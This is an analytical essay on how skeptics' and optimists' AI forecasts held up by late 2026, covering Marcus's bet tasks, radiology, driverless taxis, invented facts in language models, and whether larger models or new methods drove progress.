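Marcus made his most precise forecast in 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. With Ernest Davis's help, Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029 and offered Musk a $100,000 bet. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them, but he never took the bet.

| AI will not be able to | Position in December 2026 | Score |
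|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives | Models take in long videos and answer such questions | Probably failed |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, beyond the literal text | Models take in whole novels and do this well | Probably failed |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | No robot is close | Held so far |
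| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Models write programs of this length, with bugs | Open |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Done for two of the longest and hardest | Failed |

The last result is the clearest. A published proof leaves out steps that readers can fill in, but a proof checker accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones, so someone has to supply everything missing. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. The next month Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages,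 so the agents covered more than 600 pages a day.

The classification is a fair sample of how mathematicians write because it combines the work of many authors over several decades, though Marcus could object that two proofs are not "arbitrary proofs." He could also object that people directed the work, but the bet's terms did not forbid supervision. The agents also did more than the bet required by finding errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

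The evidence on the kitchen task is equally clear but supports the opposite conclusion. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find things, handle wet and fragile objects and avoid hurting anyone. Brooks reported in January 2026 that robot hands with fingers had improved very slowly and that learning methods had not sped this up.

The difficulty with Marcus's forecast about code is the word "bug-free". Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a mistake, so a model could match them and Marcus would still be right. The computer-checked proofs are long pieces of code in which a program has verified every line, but they start from a precise mathematical statement rather than a conversation with a non-expert. The failures of OpenAI's own agents on complex coding tasks show that models are still uneven on ordinary software.

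Models have clearly failed one task and clearly passed another, so the bet would probably depend on the film and the novel. In February 2024, Google showed a model finding details in a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. Models can now also explain why characters act as they do, which is harder, but nobody has set a pass mark for "accurately" or "reliably". A fair test would need an unreleased film and an unpublished novel, because a model may have read what critics wrote about the famous ones. If what models can do now counts as a pass on both tasks, Musk's side already has the three it needs.

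Marcus later made a real bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks that include versions of the film, novel, code and proof items. In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of them. Although he had helped write the tasks, he could not say whether the count was four or zero. The bet on image composition had needed a judge because it was also hard to tell whether a system had succeeded.

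## What systems in use showed: radiology, driving and invented facts

Skeptics' most accurate predictions were about how neural networks would perform outside the laboratory. Marcus's 2022 essay used radiologists, driverless cars and language models that invent facts as examples. People arguing about these examples often conflated average ability, worst-case reliability and economic adoption. Average ability is how often a system gets a typical case right, which most benchmarks measure. Worst-case reliability is how badly it fails on the cases that are hardest for it, and whether it gives any warning. Economic adoption is how much people use the system and how much work it takes over.

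Suppose a program reads 99% of scans correctly and a doctor reads 97%. If the program sometimes misses bleeding that any doctor would notice, and reports those scans as normal with full confidence, a hospital could reasonably prefer the doctor despite the program's higher average accuracy. A hospital that preferred the program might still find that no insurer would pay for the program's readings.

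### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying, "It might be 10 years." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and did not object. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans says Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the reading of images, but not to give advice about training radiologists.

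Marcus wrote in 2022 that not a single radiologist had been replaced, and his 2024 report card marked this "Still true." The number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 job openings in May 2026. Because training takes five or six years, if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, four or five yearly classes of about 1,200 people would now be missing, or roughly one radiologist in seven.

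About half of radiologists in the United States use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used it in 2025, but the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* found that it was not yet reducing workloads overall. Drafting reports was the most helpful use, but only 24% of the departments that used AI for this said it saved work.

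#### How well the models read

On narrow tasks, networks have matched radiologists for years. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The program rated each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist instead of two then read most of them, which cut the reading work by 44%, according to ecancer. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group. The difference, about 82 cancers against 93, could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse.

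General-purpose models improved quickly on harder and more varied images. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

The second version of the test, with 200 cases, also measures reliability. A model states its confidence in each answer, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer at the same confidence would gain. "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models of 2026 were nearly as accurate as radiologists. But on the confidence-weighted score, radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best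 model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

Checking one model's answer with a second model may not help much. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested frontier models on 32 real patient cases, and on about a third of them every model gave a fluent, confident and wrong answer. The cases were deliberately hard, so the result doesn't estimate everyday error rates, but it suggests that different companies' models share weaknesses.

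#### Why the job remained

AI has not replaced radiologists, partly for a technical reason that skeptics had emphasized. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a program's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital other than the one that supplied its data. Most approved programs also look for only one finding in one type of image. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave similar bright streaks.

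Combining a program with a doctor doesn't automatically fix this. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with prompts from an early program found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films unaided found 68%. Many of those given prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. The MASAI result shows that a better program and a better division of work can avoid the problem.

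The other reasons have little to do with the limits of neural networks. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay only if a licensed physician does the final read, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If AI had halved that time, it would have cut their work by 18%. But caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so their work would still have grown by about 3% (1.25 × 0.82 ≈ 1.03). The share of time spent reading may be higher today, since many radiologists now work from home and do little else.

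For these other reasons, radiologists' employment is poor evidence of what the models can do. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes the models could already replace many radiologists if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's article disputes this, and the RadLE results give it some support.

Hinton's advice was bad, and his forecast about the profession failed. In 2025 he said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that AI would make radiologists more efficient and accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. His forecast about images was far closer to correct than the employment figures suggest, but after ten years it still fell a little short on difficult cases.

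### Driving and rare situations

Skeptics argued that no training set for driverless cars could cover everything that happens on a road. The 2022 essay gave the example of a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, forcing the human driver to take over. The same year, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that machine learning had developed on tasks such as choosing advertisements, where mistakes do little harm. Researchers had therefore become used to calling a problem solved when a benchmark score was high, a poor standard for tasks where one failure can kill.

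Rare events matter so much in driving because there can be so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles has met a strange situation about every 100,000 miles, but it has seen each kind only about once, which is hardly enough to learn from.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, served 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that it has at least 3,600 cars and covers about 1,500 square miles (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in October (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, though its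 cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's safety record covers 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

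Waymo made these calculations itself, but its earlier research has passed peer review and it reports its crashes to federal authorities. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The mileage is also too small to conclude much about deaths alone. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance.

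#### What the cars rely on

Waymo's success is only partly a success for scaling. Its cars rely mostly on neural networks to recognize objects and predict how they will move, and Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that these predictions improve with training compute by a power law, much as language models do. But the cars also use detailed maps, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so the networks have less to infer from camera images. Tesla relies on cameras and a large network without lidar or detailed maps, which is closer to pure scaling. In January 2026 Brooks did not consider Tesla's taxi service truly operational.

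Waymo's cars can also send requests for help to remote workers. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a stop sign, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The cars had a reasonable rule for dark lights, and the trouble came from simultaneous requests across the fleet, whereas skeptics had mostly imagined a single car misinterpreting a strange scene.

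Brooks predicted in January 2018 that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pickup and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, before 2032. On a plain reading, this prediction has failed, since Waymo's customers have been choosing their own pickup points for years. Brooks now has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but depend on people whom companies don't disclose. He includes gig workers who are paid about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. His point about cost is fair, but passengers already have the driverless service he said would take until 2032.

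Other doubts were soon outdated. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times quoted Brooks as saying that there were "no self driving cars deployed", and two months later Marcus wrote that there was still no commercial rollout. But Waymo was already charging for driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. The broad claim that rare situations would defeat learned systems has proved wrong in the areas Waymo serves. Skeptics were right that the cars would need much more than a larger network. They were also right that progress would be slow, since Google had started the project in 2009.

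### Invented facts

Skeptics predicted that language models would keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Marcus complained in 2022 that OpenAI's latest attempt to fix the problem still produced "authoritative nonsense". In August 2023 the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable." Sam Altman had said that summer that the problem would be much less severe within a year and a half or two years. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, went further and predicted that developers would largely eliminate it by 2025.

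OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, gives comparable figures for several models. OpenAI chose questions that its earlier models often got wrong, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. None of the models in the table could search the web.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 62.5% | 37% | Under 1% |
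| o4-mini (April 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-4.5, the very large model, made fewer errors because it had learned more facts. The last two models are small and have learned about equally few, but the newer one made a third as many errors because it usually declined to answer when it lacked the relevant fact. Learning more facts and declining to answer are largely independent ways to reduce errors, so a more capable model doesn't always invent fewer facts. The Decoder reported that in 2026 Meta nearly halved the rate at which Muse Spark 1.1 invented facts, mostly by having it decline more questions, while Grok 4.5 had learned more facts than its predecessor but also invented more.

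#### Why models guess

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave a two-part explanation for invented facts. The first part is about pretraining. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under their theory, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

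The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with even a 5% chance of being right then gains by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, guessing pays only above 50%, and with c = 9 only above 90%. RadLE's second version applies the first of these penalties to answers given with full confidence.

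A program that answers only what it can look up, and otherwise declines to answer, never invents facts. Invention is therefore not inevitable, which is also a reply to Bender. But such a program would be much less useful, so developers have to choose how often their models should decline.

#### What search changed

With web search, GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA rose from 38% to 90%. OpenAI also gave models access to search and checked their answers to questions typical of ChatGPT's users. It found at least one major false claim in 22% of o3's answers and 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning.

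Search does not help if the model misreads a page or finds the wrong one. In 2024 a Stanford group tested legal research tools that look up real documents before answering, and the tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Marcus counts this kind of lookup as one of the symbolic techniques he had urged. It is an addition to the network, though a search engine contains no rules of reasoning.

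Altman's forecast came true roughly on time. Suleyman's failed, because errors in 4.8% of answers are still a great many for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The error rate fell but errors did not disappear, so the skeptics' prediction has held only if it meant that some errors would remain.

### How adoption differed from reliability

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning is at its best when rough results will do and the stakes are low. This prediction about reliability has held up better than most skeptical claims about ability. It has held up even as models have become much more capable, because people have fewer chances to notice a model's errors when it is right more often.

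It was a less reliable guide to adoption. Driverless taxis have the strongest safety record of the three technologies, yet they cover about 0.05% of the country's land. Language models spread much faster despite making far more mistakes, partly because a user can check a draft or a piece of code and easily discard it, while a passenger can't reject a turn into traffic after the car has made it.

Skeptics who said that whole professions would survive have so far been right about radiology. They relied on their knowledge of the work, the law and the demand for radiologists, and hardly at all on a theory of what neural networks can learn.

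## Whether larger models or new methods produced the gains

Many of the verdicts so far depend on why models improved after 2022. From 2023 to late 2025, new methods were probably the main cause, at least at OpenAI, where most of the gain came from training models to reason. Skeptics who said that scaling alone would not be enough therefore have a good case about those years. But developers applied the new methods to very large networks, and the methods might have achieved little on smaller ones. In 2026 pretraining began to contribute much more again, partly because developers had found better ways of doing it.

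### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers who try to separate the effects of larger models and new methods usually estimate how much computation an older method would have needed to match a newer one. If it would have needed three times as much, methods have improved threefold. A company that adopts the newer method and also uses five times as much computation has, in effect, increased its computation fifteenfold.

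Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much better methods and greater computation each contributed to the improvement of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Better methods halved the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy about every eight months, but growth in computation accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. They studied only pretraining and left out chains of thought and fine-tuning, so their result is weak evidence about the years that followed.

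A later study covers the start of that period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F the number of operations used to train it, k the value of extra computation and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from families of Llama models that Meta had trained in several sizes by the same recipe. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and b rose by about 0.30. Better methods therefore account for slightly more than half of the gain, and the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The remaining 0.25 units would require computation to grow about 4.4-fold a year, which is close to how fast the largest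 training runs actually grew.

The estimate is very uncertain because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. The yearly gain from methods could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that extra computation could explain the whole improvement at the frontier. They analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Using a regression, they attributed 77% of the best early model's performance to computation, and 88% of the best late model's.

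That conclusion depends heavily on which models Mertens and colleagues compared. Their best early model is Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4 came out in the same period and, by outside estimates, had used over 20 times as much computation. Their best late model is GPT-4.5, which was unusually large and had no reasoning training. They found that it used computation less efficiently than other OpenAI models. Size is bound to explain most of the difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. In a comparison of GPT-4 with o3, methods would explain much more of the difference.

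Estimates are higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. A few inefficiently trained models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, probably inflate the figure.

### Methods that need scale

The formula with k and b assumes that a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks, some with old methods and some with new ones. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation of an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) to reach an easy target, and 1/29 to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the smaller improvements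 made since 2017 helped equally at every size, and together they reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computation of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer supplied 352-fold, and the Chinchilla balance between parameters and text another 3.7-fold. Since such gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

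ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest network they trained had 29 million parameters. If it is even roughly right, though, progress can't be cleanly divided between scale and methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the network for each token might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A skeptic who called that fourfold gain a new method would be right, and so would a believer who said that nobody would have seen it without scaling up.

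### GPT-4.5 as a test of larger pretraining

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes closest to a public test of what more pretraining alone could do. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. OpenAI published a comparison with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost less than a thirtieth as much per token as GPT-4.5.

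| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so performance was still improving. But the cheap reasoning model scored even higher on the first three tests, and many users hardly noticed GPT-4.5's improvement. Marcus called it a "nothing burger". When Karpathy ran a poll comparing its answers with its predecessor's, voters preferred the older model on four of the five prompts.

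Whether GPT-4.5 fell short depends on what one expected. On Ho and Denain's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. By their formula, ten times the computation should add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, giving 1.99, slightly below GPT-4.5's actual score. But *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points out that a model released two years later should also benefit from better methods. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, GPT-4.5 had in effect 160 times GPT-4's computation and should have reached about 2.45. The extra computation seems to have raised the score about as much as expected, but two years of better methods added surprisingly little.

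GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller network. This is weaker evidence against the value of larger models than it seems. Epoch AI explains that doing the same with GPT-4.5 would have required a lot of testing, computation and new training data, at a time when competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something quickly.

### What reasoning training added

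To train a model to reason, developers give a pretrained network problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests. The network writes many chains of thought for each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make those that led to a right answer more likely. Over many rounds it learns useful habits, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits lengthen its chains of thought, which takes more inference compute, and up to a point its accuracy rises with that compute. A user can increase inference compute further by having the model make many attempts and choosing among them, as OpenAI did with o3 on ARC.

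In January 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually clean demonstration that further training can improve a network without enlarging it. DeepSeek took a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters and trained it further using only rewards, which raised its accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. Size still seems to have helped, since similar training brought a network with 32 billion parameters to only 47%. But the smaller network came from another company and had learned from different text, so size may not fully explain the gap.

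The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show the same thing for its own models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) presents them alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

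GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a clearly lower loss. o3 scored 22 points more with almost the same loss, so its gain must have come from post-training and from the inference compute that reasoning uses. Anthropic's figures are similar. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The last of them was Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering. (The two companies' losses are not comparable. Among other differences, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides words into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token.)

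Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That may go slightly too far, because OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which could hide some improvement. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. But the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 doesn't depend on the change of tokens.

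The timing fits less neatly. Epoch AI dates the speedup in the best models' capabilities to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though an estimate from so few models could easily be off by some months. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that reasoning training explains both speedups but took effect later at Anthropic. Others attribute the second speedup to AI agents helping with research. Anthropic's pretraining was also improving at about that time, so the dates alone can't establish the cause.

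### Kaplan on the gains of 2026

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run.

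Anthropic's pretraining has still improved a great deal, with loss falling from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If computation per run stayed modest, much of that improvement must have come from better data and methods. Such gains don't count as scaling under the strict definition, which covers only more pretraining of the same kind.

But the largest Claude models may be exceptions. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a network about five times larger. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reward training. A company short of chips would therefore find fewer new methods.

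Better pretraining doesn't translate directly into capability either. OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since the start of 2026, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that improvement on measures of capability sped up much less.

### Are models with tools hybrids?

Marcus has argued since 2024 that the new methods are the ones he asked for. In July 2025 he wrote that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could write and run code. Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts. A program that multiplies x by y works for any two numbers, which is a kind of rule his small networks of 1997 could not learn. He had made the same argument about AlphaProof, a DeepMind system in which a network proposes proof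 steps and a checker rejects the invalid ones.

The usual reply is that the network learns to use these tools and that its design has hardly changed. It decides when to run a program, writes the program and interprets the error messages, all without hand-written rules. Pachocki similarly writes that AI methods in general mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one large predictor. Code interpreters and proof checkers had also existed for decades without being able to solve word problems.

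One way to judge the dispute is to test models without tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without a code interpreter and 99.5% with one, and models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with no tools at all. Marcus was therefore wrong to think that networks would need symbolic machinery to reason at this level, though he was right that adding it would make them more accurate. Above all, it makes them more trustworthy, as he also predicted, because mathematicians can rely on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without trusting the network that wrote it.

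### Sutskever and the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At NeurIPS the following month he said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," reasoning that there is only one internet to learn from. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

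Many people took this to mean that progress would stop. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. He was claiming that scaling is insufficient, much as Marcus had in 2018. Sutskever's earlier remark about a plateau fits OpenAI's losses for 2024 and 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, but not those for 2026. By then he was also running a company founded on the hope of finding a better approach, so he had a stake in the question.

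Other researchers see reasoning training as another form of scaling. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily each time it multiplied the computation used for reward training or for answering. OpenAI then used about ten times as much computation to train o3, and xAI said that it had used about as much computation for Grok 4's reward training as for its pretraining. Sutton had named search and learning in *The Bitter Lesson* as the two methods that benefit most from added computation, and reasoning models use both.

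This describes what happened after 2024 well, but researchers had to make reward training work on language models before anyone could scale it up. Reward training also works best where a program can check the answer, whereas pretraining can use almost any text.

### Three verdicts under both readings

Two of the three verdicts below depend on whether scaling means pretraining alone or also includes the newer methods.

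| Prediction | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2023: GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | Held | Failed |
| Kambhampati, 2023: language models retrieve plans and need an outside program to check them | Held so far | Failed |
| Chollet, 2017: no amount of data will let a deep learning model turn a product description into a codebase | Failed | Failed |

If Gates's prediction is read strictly, as a claim about scaling up pretraining, he was right, because OpenAI's pretraining loss had hardly improved by the time of GPT-5. But he named a product, so it is fairer to judge his prediction by the product's capabilities, whichever methods produced them.

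Kambhampati's group was right about models without reasoning training, and only reasoning models have since succeeded without an outside checker. A believer in strict scaling could object that the much better pretrained networks of 2026 might not need reasoning training to do this. Outsiders can't test this because the leading developers no longer release their best networks without that training.

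The verdict on Chollet stays the same because his claim covered every kind of deep learning, not only pretraining.
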